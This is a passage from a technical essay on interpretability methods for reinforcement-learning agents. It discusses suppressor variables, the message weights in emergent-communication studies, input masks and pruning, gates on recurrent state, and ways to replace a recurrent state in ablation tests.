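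The leftover variance $U_h$ helps here too. Because a real recurrent layer applies nonlinear functions like tanh to its inputs, the analyst should predict the state's contribution from $o_t$ with a flexible model instead of a linear one.

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing controller avoids the simplest form of this problem, but its recurrent network was trained by prediction, so $h_t$ should contain a forecast of $z_t$. Where the forecast is good, the information in $h_t$ comes from the past but largely duplicates the current frame.

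### Inputs that cancel noise

A state can also earn a large weight without containing any information about the right action. Imagine a robot whose angle sensor has an unknown offset that changes from episode to episode. The reading is $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is the true angle to the target and $d$ is the offset. The robot measures the offset at the start and stores it, so its state is $x_2=d$. The best steering score is

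$$x_1-x_2=s$$

with weights of 1 and −1. Knowing the offset alone would give the robot no idea which way to turn, but its weight is as large as the weight on the reading.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same arrangement in brain recordings, where one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. Statisticians call an input like the second channel a suppressor variable.

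A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. The second channel's correlation with the condition is only 0.04, but its noise is negatively correlated with the first channel's, so adding it cancels some of that noise. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

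Haufe and colleagues distinguish between the weights, which specify how to combine the inputs into a score, and the activation pattern, which specifies how strongly the resulting signal appears in each input. Suppose a matrix of weights $W$ extracts signals $\hat s=W^\top x$ from inputs $x$ with mean zero. The pattern is the matrix $A$ in a model that runs the other way:

$$x=A\,\hat s+\varepsilon$$

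where the noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s^\top$ and averaging removes the noise term and leaves $\Sigma_x W=A\,\Sigma_{\hat s}$, where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the signals. Hence

$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

With a single score, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, the covariance of each input with the score. In the two-channel example, the weights are proportional to $(1,2)$ and the pattern is proportional to $(1,0)$, which correctly shows that only the first channel differs between the conditions. The robot's pattern is also proportional to $(1,0)$. Weights and patterns can agree only if the inputs are uncorrelated, and they are exactly proportional only if the inputs also have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of brain data, and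 I don't expect it to be true of an observation and a recurrent state either.

Activation patterns, though, are not a good measure of reliance. The pattern gives the stored offset a value of zero, even though the robot relies heavily on it. If the angle and the offset are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, replacing the offset with one from another episode would change the steering direction on about 30% of steps.

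Patterns can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If an agent's score is $o$, and a state copies $o$ but has no connection to the score, the pattern is $(1,1)$. The state's entry is as large as that of $o$ because the state varies with the score, even though the agent can't use it.

Each input's covariance share is proportional to its weight times its entry in the pattern. So the unconnected copy correctly gets a share of zero, but so does the robot's offset. The leftover variance $U_h$ does reflect the offset. The sensor reading predicts only half of the offset's variance, so in this example $U_h$ is half the variance of the score.

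Not every suppressor gets a large weight. If the robot's record of the offset has its own error, with the same variance as the offset, the best weight on the record shrinks from −1 to −0.5.

### Tests against known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested weights and other importance measures on data where the researchers chose which inputs mattered. They generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, each 8×8 pixels, at five signal strengths. The class of an image affected pixels in the upper-left and lower-left corners. An unrelated distractor affected the upper-left and upper-right corners, and all pixels had correlated noise. They then trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength.

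The raw weights and permutation importance both highlighted the upper-right corner, which contained no information about the class. Permutation importance shuffles one input across examples and measures how much the errors increase. Wilming and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while the activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1 on the clearest data.

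These scores depend on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically related to the class, which they distinguish from influencing the model's decision. Their classifiers did use the upper-right pixels, to subtract the distractor from the upper-left ones. For a study of reliance, then, permutation importance correctly highlighted the upper-right pixels. It scored them much higher than the lower-left pixels, which carried the signal without the distractor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same disagreement mathematically for two inputs. A suppressor's activation pattern is zero, while its permutation importance is positive when the inputs are positively correlated.

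The test therefore supports only the conclusion that a large weight is poor evidence that an input contains information about the task. In a linear classifier with uncancelled suppressor weights like these, a large weight may still be decent evidence that the classifier uses the input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the suppressor problem also affects common methods for explaining non-linear models, so adding hidden layers does not avoid it.

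### Rescaled units

The doubling and halving of ReLU weights in the previous section works with any positive factor $c$. For a unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$,

$$v\operatorname{ReLU}(w^\top x+b)=\frac{v}{c}\operatorname{ReLU}(c\,w^\top x+c\,b)$$

A network with one hidden unit per input can compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(o)+\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$, where $o$ is the observation and $h$ is the state, with all four weights equal to 1. It computes the same function if the observation has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, and the state has an incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 100. The observation's incoming weight is then 10,000 times the state's, although both inputs affect the output in the same way. So a policy can still rely on the state when its incoming weight is tiny, if later layers amplify the signal.

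How far does training actually push units apart like this? Since rescaling leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$w^\top\nabla_w L+b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the equality of the two sides means that $\lVert w\rVert^2+b^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays at its initial value. A network that starts out balanced is therefore unlikely to develop extreme imbalances in this idealised case. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, don't preserve the difference.

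Rescaling can also make weight size misleading in a linear readout. If a trainable encoder produces the observation features, training can make the features ten times smaller and the readout weights ten times larger. Each feature's contribution, its weight times its value, stays the same, so comparing contributions avoids the problem. The equivalent precaution in a ReLU layer is to multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weights before comparing units.

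### Weights that training never removed

An irrelevant input can keep a sizeable weight because training barely reduces it, if at all. Suppose a linear model learns to predict a number by minimising half the average squared error, and one input $h$ is pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient for its weight is $\sigma^2 w_h$, so each update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\sigma^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, the weight has practically vanished after 1,000 updates, but with $\sigma=0.02$, about 96% of it remains after 10,000. For the never-active cells in Goworek and colleagues' heat maps, $\sigma=0$, so their weights don't change unless training includes a penalty on weight size.

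In this example the surviving weight contributes little, so scaling it by the input's spread would show this. Reinforcement learning does less to remove irrelevant contributions, because noise in the score matters to training only if it lowers reward. When two actions are equally good, an irrelevant input can decide between them indefinitely, as the bell does for the invented agent in the first section that chose between buttons 2 and 3. The agent's weights on the bell affect its behaviour, even though they could be left over from before training. In a softmax policy, the gradient also shrinks as the probability of one action approaches 1, so any unnecessary weights that remain at that point are likely to stay.

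Comparing the trained weights with their starting values shows which ones moved, but a weight can move without being useful. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it keeps taking normal-sized steps even on a weight whose gradient is pure noise. After $T$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, such a weight has typically moved about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from its starting value, if nothing pulls it back.

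### Agents that ignored each other's messages

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found several of these problems in trained agents, though the input they studied was a message from another agent rather than a memory. Two agents played matrix games, in which a table of payoffs gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. Both agents saw both players' payoffs. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted simultaneously. Each message was a one-hot vector (all zeros except a single 1), and sending one carried no penalty.

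The payoff tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages respectively. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In the main experiment, the researchers drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Each agent had a two-layer feed-forward network with separate linear outputs for its action, message and return estimate. The researchers trained the agents for 250,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged most results over ten random seeds.

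At first sight the agents had learned to talk. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The measure is zero if the message gives no clue to the action. In 2×2 games it averaged about 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random messages. In some pairs, one agent clearly announced what it was about to do.

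Lowe and colleagues compared the message input norm, which is the size of the first-layer weights that multiply the incoming message, with the norm of the weights on the payoffs. They report that the two were of similar magnitude, but give no figures for either. This similarity seemed to confirm that the other agent was listening.

To find out whether messages affected actions, they developed a test called the causal influence of communication (CIC). Jaques and colleagues introduced the measure independently, according to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024). The test holds one game's payoffs fixed, feeds the receiver every possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities. It then calculates the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action within that game, as a measure of reliance in action. This mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence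 between the receiver's action probabilities given a message and its average probabilities over all messages.

The results come from five seeds and 1,000 test games per seed:

| Payoff table | Possible messages | Lowest CIC | Mean CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

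Lowe and colleagues say the lowest value means that a message has no effect on the action. But that value should be zero, because if the agent ignores the message, $p(a,m)=p(a)\,p(m)$ and every logarithm in the sum is $\log 1=0$. The later implementation in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) would give an ignored signal a score of zero for this reason.

The value 1.386 also can't be ordinary mutual information. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) states that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. With two actions, that entropy is at most $\ln 2\approx0.693$.

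The three floors are $\ln 4$, $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$, the logarithms of the numbers of messages. Lowe and colleagues don't explain these floors, and their printed formula doesn't produce them. One possible cause is an extra division by $p(m)$ inside the logarithm. With $M$ equally likely messages, that would add exactly $\ln M$ to every score.

If the floor is a constant added to each result, the meaningful quantity is the excess above it. In the 2×2 games, the mean excess was 0.022, about 3% of the maximum. Messages had some effect, since the result was more than 2% above the floor in 10.7% of these games. The average excess within that 10.7% could be as high as 0.2. In the 8×8 games, the effect was practically zero.

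### Why the message weights were large anyway

Lowe and colleagues trained new agents with scrambled messages, replacing each one with a random message before anyone saw it. Communication was now impossible. The average reward in 2×2 games was 1.42, compared with 1.43 for the normal agents, and the larger games showed no clear difference either. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training set-up | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
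|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows explain the apparent signalling. The action and message outputs normally share hidden layers, which learn to separate situations by the best action, so even a random linear output on top of those layers tends to produce different messages before different actions. When a separate network produced the messages, speaker consistency fell sharply. Lowe and colleagues say it completely disappeared, but about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games.

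They also trained small networks to predict the other agent's action. Leaving out that agent's message didn't significantly reduce accuracy, so the message mostly duplicated information already in the payoffs. As in the copy example, an input can be informative without giving the agent any new information. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a receiver may ignore messages no matter how informative they are.

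None of this directly explains the norm of the message weights, but several of the mechanisms above probably contributed, including scale. Suppose the message and payoff blocks in a 2×2 game have the same squared norm $N$, and the messages are random, as in the scrambled control. If the payoffs enter the network unscaled, each has a variance of 3, so together they contribute a variance of $3N$ to the hidden layer. The message activates only one of its four columns at a time, so it contributes at most $N/4$, or 8% of the total. Comparing contributions instead of norms would have corrected much of the false impression, though 8% would still look like modest use of the message.

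Some of the message norm could also come from a constant vector that doesn't depend on which message arrived. Exactly one entry of the one-hot message is 1, so adding the same vector to every message column and subtracting it from the bias doesn't change the network's output. Subtracting the average column from each message column removes this constant, just as centring the rows removes whatever all the actions share.

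Weights can also drift at random during training. Lowe and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.005. If each update used a batch of 64 episodes, there were about 3,900 updates, and a weight whose gradient was pure noise would have drifted by roughly $0.005\times\sqrt{3900}\approx0.3$. Common software gives a layer with a dozen inputs starting weights of about that size. The estimate is rough and ignores any systematic effect of noisy messages on their own weights, but it shows that ignored inputs needn't end up with small weights.

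How much of this applies to memory is less certain. The main agents had no recurrent state. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents that received the actions and messages of the previous five rounds as extra inputs, and these showed the same speaker consistency with scrambled messages. But the published results for these agents cover reward and speaker consistency, not whether they used the earlier rounds. A recurrent state also differs from a message because training often shapes it to help the policy, which makes the readout more likely to use it. The comparison is closest for agents whose state comes from a fixed or separately trained network.

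### What a weight reading can still establish

Lowe and colleagues keep the message input norm only for the zero-block test from the previous section, because an agent whose norm is exactly zero can't be listening.

When the weights are non-zero, a good first check is how strongly the observation and the state are correlated in the logged data. If every state entry is uncorrelated with every observation entry, the variance of the state's contribution equals $U_h$, and dividing it by the total variance gives the covariance share. In a linear readout, the analyst can then attribute that share of the score's variation to the state without worrying about copies or suppressors. If the correlation is strong, the analyst needs another kind of evidence to support the weights.

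In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) interpreted the message weights of a listening agent that had to find a flag in one of two corridors, with time to explore only one. The listener could see just one pixel in each direction, while the speaking agent saw the whole map. The spread of the listener's message weights widened as its success rate rose above 50%, and the researchers interpreted this as growing sensitivity to messages. They also measured the causal influence of communication (CIC). The timing makes their interpretation more plausible than the final weights alone would, but the success rate is better evidence, because a listener that ignored the messages could find the flag only half the time.

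## Training the network so that unused inputs lose their weights

Ordinary training does not penalize useless weights, so leftover weights and arbitrary units make the trained network hard to interpret. A designer can instead change the training so that ignored inputs have their gates closed or their connections removed. The new network is easier to interpret, but it may rely on different inputs from the network the analyst originally wanted to understand.

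### A mask trained on reward alone

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, give each input $x_i$ one trainable number $\beta_i$. The network receives

$$\tilde x_i=\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i}}$$

Every $\beta_i$ starts at zero, so every gate $\alpha_i$ starts at 0.5. The gates don't depend on the current observation. Training updates them by gradient descent on the loss $L$ that the reinforcement-learning algorithm already uses, with no penalty for open gates:

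$$\beta_i\leftarrow\beta_i-\eta\,\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[x_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde x_i}\Big]$$

The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is close to zero when the gate is nearly open or nearly closed, so a gate at either extreme moves slowly.

Senapati and Hanna tested the mask on 12 simulated control tasks, adding 40 irrelevant inputs to each. Twenty were random noise and 20 were fixed linear functions of the agent's action. They trained ten agents per task with each of three algorithms. Training lasted 1 million steps for SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, a related actor-critic algorithm, and 3 million for PPO. On average across the tasks, masked agents learned faster than unmasked ones and approached the performance of agents that received only the relevant inputs.

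In an arm-reaching task, all but two of the gates ended near 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the gates stayed in between, though the relevant inputs still ranked above the irrelevant ones. On one hopping task, SAC produced a much sharper mask than PPO. The published curves average each gate over ten runs, so an intermediate value such as 0.5 could mean that the gate was half open in every run, or that it was open in five runs and closed in the other five.

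The mask can learn from either the actor's loss or the critic's. When both losses trained one shared mask, the gates became useless and returns fell to nearly zero. A study of which inputs the policy uses to choose actions should give the actor its own mask, since the critic may need inputs that the actor doesn't. Senapati and Hanna tried separate masks with SAC and got comparable performance.

A half-open gate is as hard to interpret as a raw weight, since the next layer can double its weights to compensate. Senapati and Hanna's own linear analysis shows how serious this is. Their model predicts $y=mx+c$ from $x$ and an irrelevant input $d$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Write $w$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the weight, gate and gate parameter of $d$, and $w_0$ for the model's constant term. The expected updates are

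$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\alpha E,\qquad \Delta\beta=-\eta\,w\,\alpha(1-\alpha)E,\qquad E=\frac{w_0}{2}+\frac{w\alpha}{3}-\frac{c}{2}$$

They point out that a large contribution from $d$ typically pushes its gate towards zero. That is correct, but the gate doesn't get far. Dividing the second update by the first gives $d\beta/dw=w(1-\alpha)$, so with small steps the quantity

$$\beta+e^{\beta}-\tfrac12w^2$$

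keeps its starting value. Their starting weights are at most 0.71 in size, which means that $\beta$ can't fall below about −0.13 and the gate can't fall below about 0.47. The weight $w$ goes to zero instead. By the same calculation, if the weight on $x$ starts near zero, the gate on $x$ ends at 0.76 for a slope of $m=2$ but only 0.51 for $m=0.2$. A slightly useful input is then almost indistinguishable from a useless one.

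The sharper gates in the trained agents must therefore depend on something this model leaves out, perhaps an optimiser that rescales each step. Multiplying each gate by the size of its associated weights would make the comparison fairer.

### Removing and regrowing connections

Two methods from before 2025 delete connections. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) first delete a random 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first hidden layer. Every 1,000 environment steps, their algorithm then removes the 5% of remaining connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number at random positions. New connections start with a weight of zero, which has to grow before the next removal for the connection to be kept.

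Grooten and colleagues used four simulated walking and running tasks and made up to 99% of the inputs pure noise. These are the returns for TD3 when 90% of the inputs were noise:

| Task | Real inputs | Noise inputs | Ordinary TD3 | TD3 with regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 3,384 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 153 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 153 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
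| Hopper | 11 | 99 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

During training, connections moved from the noise inputs to the real ones. Some of HalfCheetah's 17 real inputs also ended with fewer connections than the roughly 51 they started with. Grooten and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't need those inputs.

The noise inputs could not have lost all their connections, because the method fixes the total number. With 170 inputs, 256 hidden units and 20% of the connections kept, HalfCheetah's network always has 8,704 connections. The 17 real inputs can have at most $17\times256=4{,}352$ of them, so the 153 noise inputs must keep an average of at least 28 each. With 99% noise, each noise input must keep an average of at least 49, barely below the starting average of about 51. Agents trained with that much noise still averaged a return of about 10,000 with SAC, so they must have limited the effect of the noise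 mainly through the sizes of the weights. Connection counts are therefore useful mainly for ranking inputs.

The method handles inputs that are always zero well. In the version of Humanoid used here, a software fault fixes the contact-force readings at zero. A new connection to such an input receives no gradient, so its weight stays at zero and it is among the first connections removed at the next pruning step. Noise with a non-zero mean is harder to filter. On HalfCheetah with 98% noise inputs, moving the noise's mean from 0 to 4 reduced the return from 9,250 to 637. This could matter for a recurrent state, whose entries may have means far from zero.

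### Pruning a policy and training it again

In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) train a policy and only then delete the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitude across all layers. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values and train again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain, and some inputs have lost all their connections.

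In Cart-Pole, pruning kept the pole's angle and angular velocity and removed the cart's position and velocity. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, it kept only the two angular velocities. Walker2D agents reached full performance with 11 of 22 inputs, but Ant agents needed 22 of 28. The largest test was a maze game with 1,200 binary inputs, where pruning removed the inputs for squares that a patrolling enemy could never reach. A new, fully connected network given only the remaining inputs learned the game as quickly as one given all 1,200. Vischer and colleagues also successfully trained agents on only the two remaining inputs in Cart-Pole and in Acrobot.

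This retraining is good evidence that the surviving inputs are sufficient. The pruning is less reliable, because it compares weights across layers, and the scale of each layer's weights depends on how the designer initialised them. A common initialisation scheme gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, so pruning removes a larger share of the weights in those layers. Vischer and colleagues found that making the input layer's initial weights ten times smaller helped to identify the unnecessary inputs within a few rounds, but that shrinking them further led to too much being removed. An input measured in small units, such as millimetres instead of metres, may also be wrongly pruned, because its values are larger and need only a small weight.

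### Does a closed gate describe the original policy?

A closed gate or a missing connection shows that the new policy doesn't use that input. If the new policy also performs well, the input is unnecessary for good performance. The original policy may still have relied on it.

The colour-storing agent from the first section loses half its return without its state, although the lamp stays on throughout. If a designer trains a new agent with a small penalty for using the state, the new agent's best strategy is to follow the lamp and close the gate. The closed gate correctly shows that the task doesn't need memory ($G=0$), but it would be wrong to conclude that the colour-storing agent didn't use its state.

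Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. In *Gated Memory Policy*, they added a gate that switches access to past images and actions on or off. On standard manipulation tasks that require no memory, the gate was almost always off. Yet ungated policies with 120 steps of history did significantly worse on those tasks than policies with no history. The extra history should have done no harm if the ungated policies had ignored it. The gap between 817 and 4,968 on Humanoid also suggests that irrelevant inputs affected the trained policy's actions, although the noise inputs might have slowed learning without much affecting those actions.

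An analyst can study the original policy by leaving it unchanged and training only the mask. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this with an existing expert policy, which chooses almost the same actions with the mask as without it. This is much closer to testing which inputs the policy relies on when it acts. But it shows only that the visible inputs are enough to reproduce the behaviour, so the expert could still use a masked input that duplicates a visible one.

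Redundant inputs are a problem for all these methods. In the previous section, the weights on two exact copies of an input started at 0.1 and −0.1 and ended at 0.6 and 0.4. Pruning removes the second copy because its final weight is smaller, and the first copy's weight then grows to 1. If the starting weights had been swapped, pruning would have removed the first copy instead. A mask without a penalty can leave both gates open, while a penalty on open gates favours keeping one, and the starting values again determine which.

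*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found redundant inputs in the Atari game Freeway. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that sees the whole screen scores 1, an agent that saw only a selected set of pixels scored about 0.99. An agent that saw only the remaining pixels did similarly well. Testing just one of these masks would have suggested that the hidden pixels were useless, but the agent can do without them only while the other pixels are available. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps to expose this redundancy, because redundant inputs may keep their weights in some runs and lose them in others.

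### Putting a gate on the recurrent state

No published study appears to have applied a mask like Senapati and Hanna's to the recurrent state of a reinforcement-learning policy. Their networks had no recurrent state. The closest relative is the agent in Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, which combines an LSTM's state $h_t$ with a vector $r_t$ read from a separate memory store:

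$$z_t=g_t\odot r_t+(1-g_t)\odot h_t$$

PPO trains the gate $g_t$ along with everything else, and the policy acts on $z_t$. The current observation reaches the policy mainly through $h_t$, so the gate selects between two memories rather than between memory and observation.

Shchendrigin and colleagues fixed the gate at different values in trained agents. In a T-Maze where a marker in the corridor can reverse the correct turn, the learned gate gave a success rate of 1.00. Success fell to 0.83 with the gate set to 0, which removes the memory store, to 0.45 at 0.5, and to 0.26 at 1. If the gate measured reliance on the store, 0.5 should have done less damage than 0. The later layers had probably adapted to the learned mixture and worked poorly with a different one. The learned gate also changed little at the markers, where its average fell by only 0.03. *Been There, Done That* (2018) reports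 a similarly small difference in an agent whose gates control recalled memories. The gates averaged 0.365 when the agent went on to choose correctly and 0.358 when it didn't.

A gate that can close completely would be easier to interpret. Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, built one for updates to a recurrent state:

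$$\Lambda(s)=\max(0,\tanh s)$$

Training adds noise to $s$ and applies a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each gate that opens. Trained with PPO on a set of grid-world tasks, the gated agent matched or beat the success rate of an LSTM agent. However, a closed gate in this design leaves the memory unchanged, and the policy may still act on that memory at every step. A test of reliance needs a gate that controls what the policy reads.

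In a parallel wiring, one gate for the whole state block is enough:

$$y_t=W_o\,o_t+\alpha W_h\,h_t+b,\qquad \alpha=\Lambda(\beta+\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the training noise, and the loss rises by $\lambda$ whenever $\alpha>0$. In the finished agent $\varepsilon=0$, so a negative $\beta$ gives an exactly zero block. Because only the state carries a cost, training has a reason to take any duplicated information from the observation.

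A series wiring needs more care. Multiplying $h_{t-1}$ by a gate would weaken the memory again at every step, so even a gate of 0.9 would leave only 0.5% of a stored value after 50 steps, unless the network kept refreshing it. A better design computes a second, memoryless state $h_t^0=f(0,o_t)$ and gives the readout

$$z_t=h_t^0+\alpha\,(h_t-h_t^0)$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary agent. With $\alpha=0$ the policy receives only what the recurrent layer can compute from the current observation.

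Choosing $\lambda$ is hard. When Gao and colleagues trained their gate together with the policy, the gate tended to open, since extra history helped the network fit its training data. A strong penalty closed the gate even on tasks that needed memory. The team instead trained one policy with history and another without, compared their errors on held-out demonstrations, and trained the gate to open only where history had clearly helped. The resulting gate was closed 73% of the time in a colour-matching task that requires memory. Reinforcement learning usually has no demonstrations to compare against, so an experimenter would have to try several values of $\lambda$ and check that the gate opens on a task like the T-Maze.

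Whether the gate starts open or closed could also affect the result. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets up a transformer so that it can start as a policy that uses only the current observation, and a nearly closed gate would do the same here. But a gate of the form $\Lambda$ receives no gradient while it is closed, so it can recover only when the noise opens it. With the noise variance of 0.1 that Gumbsch and colleagues used, the noise opens the gate on about 26% of samples at $\beta=-0.2$ and on fewer than one in a thousand at $\beta=-1$. A gate could therefore stay closed on a task where memory would help, so the experimenter should train some agents with the gate open at the start and others with it closed.

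## Replacing the state in a finished agent: what to put in its place

An ablation directly tests whether a trained policy relies on its recurrent state. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and lets the agent act, but overwrites the recurrent state at every step with a replacement that carries no information about the current episode. $D$ is the resulting change in the agent's actions, and $\Delta J$ is the change in its return.

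In a parallel wiring, the replacement goes only into the readout's copy of $h_t$, and the recurrent network keeps running on its own state. In a series wiring, the replacement takes the place of $h_{t-1}$, and the network recomputes $h_t$ from it, so the current observation still reaches the readout. An LSTM carries both a hidden state and a cell state from one step to the next, and the experimenter has to replace both.

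### Six replacements

In the table, $\bar h$ is the average state over logged episodes, $h_s^{(j)}$ is the state at step $s$ of another episode $j$, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $h_0$ is the state at the start of every episode. The formulas are for a readout that receives $h_t$. In a series wiring, the first five formulas apply to $h_{t-1}$ instead.

| Replacement | Formula | Question it answers |
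|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $h'=0$ | Can the agent act with this input switched off? |
| Average | $h'=\bar h$ | Does it matter that the state varies? |
| Shuffled | $h'=h_s^{(j)}$, with $j$ and $s$ random | Does it matter that the state comes from this moment of this episode? |
| Matched | $h'=h_s^{(j)}$, where $o_s^{(j)}\approx o_t$ | Does the state add anything to the current observation? |
| Noise | $h'=h_t+\sigma\varepsilon$ | How precise does the state have to be? |
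| Reset and replay | $h'=f(\dots f(f(h_0,o_{t-k+1}),o_{t-k+2})\dots,o_t)$ | How far back does the agent's memory have to reach? |

Replacing the state with zeros is the easiest option to program, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Suppose an agent's score is $o+2h-6$ and its state $h$ always equals 3. The state then holds no memory and only cancels the constant. Setting it to zero leaves $o-6$, which would wreck the policy, while setting it to its average changes nothing. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) recommend the average because a network may have learned to use its state as a constant offset. Many recurrent agents also start each episode with a state of zeros, so setting the state to zero at every step in effect keeps them at the beginning of the episode.

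The average can also be a poor replacement, because the agent may never have that state. If a T-Maze agent has a state entry of 0.9 when the treasure is up and −0.9 when it is down, the average is 0. The entry is never 0 at the junction, so the agent's choice there depends on how the network happens to treat that value.

A shuffled state is at least one that the network produced. Drawing it from a random step $s$ can be a problem, though, because this also removes the agent's information about elapsed time. Setting $s=t$ keeps that information, so comparing the two versions shows whether the agent uses its state to track time. When there are only two possible memories, as in the T-Maze, a random donor episode has the same memory half the time. Even an agent that relies completely on its memory would therefore change its turn in only about half the episodes.

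Matching is simple when observations are discrete, because the experimenter can look for other moments with exactly the same observation. For continuous observations, the experimenter can use a method from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The experimenter first converts every variable to a normal distribution by matching quantiles, then fits a regression that predicts the input of interest from the others. Next, they shuffle the regression's errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the result to the original scale. If a normal distribution describes the dependence between the converted variables, the new values have the same joint distribution as the real ones.

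Shuffling the errors without the conversion can produce values outside the range of the data. In a GRU, for example, a state entry might come out as 1.1, although the network can't produce anything above 1. For a state with many entries, it makes sense to shuffle the errors as whole vectors, which preserves the relationships between their entries.

Reset and replay can test the memory lengths from the first section in practice. The experimenter increases $k$ until the agent acts normally. With $k=1$ in a series wiring, only the current observation gets through. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their CartPole agents this way. In a T-Maze with a 50-cell corridor, the replay should work only if it includes the first observation. If the recurrent layer also takes past actions as input, the replay has to include them.

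Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement total if it is independent of the input the network is processing, and partial otherwise. Zeros, averages and fully shuffled states are total. Adding noise is partial, because $h_t+\sigma\varepsilon$ still contains $h_t$. Matched states and replays are also partial, because they are chosen to keep some information about the present.

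### Three replacements applied to one policy

The earlier agent scores its two actions by $10\,o-9\,h$, where $h$ copies $o$. Here we assume $o$ is standard normal. With $h$ intact, the score is $o$, so the agent prefers the first action whenever $o$ is positive.

With the average state, $\bar h=0$, the score is $10\,o$. This always has the same sign as $o$, so the preferred action never changes.

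With a shuffled state $h'$, the score is $10\,o-9\,h'$, where $h'$ is independent of $o$ and also standard normal. The new score has variance $100+81=181$, and its correlation with the old score is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(10\,o-9\,h',\;o)}{\sqrt{181}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{181}}\approx0.743$$

Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability

$$1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}=1-\frac{0.733}{3.142}\approx0.767$$

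The preferred action therefore stays the same on about 77% of steps and changes on the other 23%.

With a matched state, $h'=o$ again, because only one state ever accompanies a given observation. Neither the score nor the action changes.

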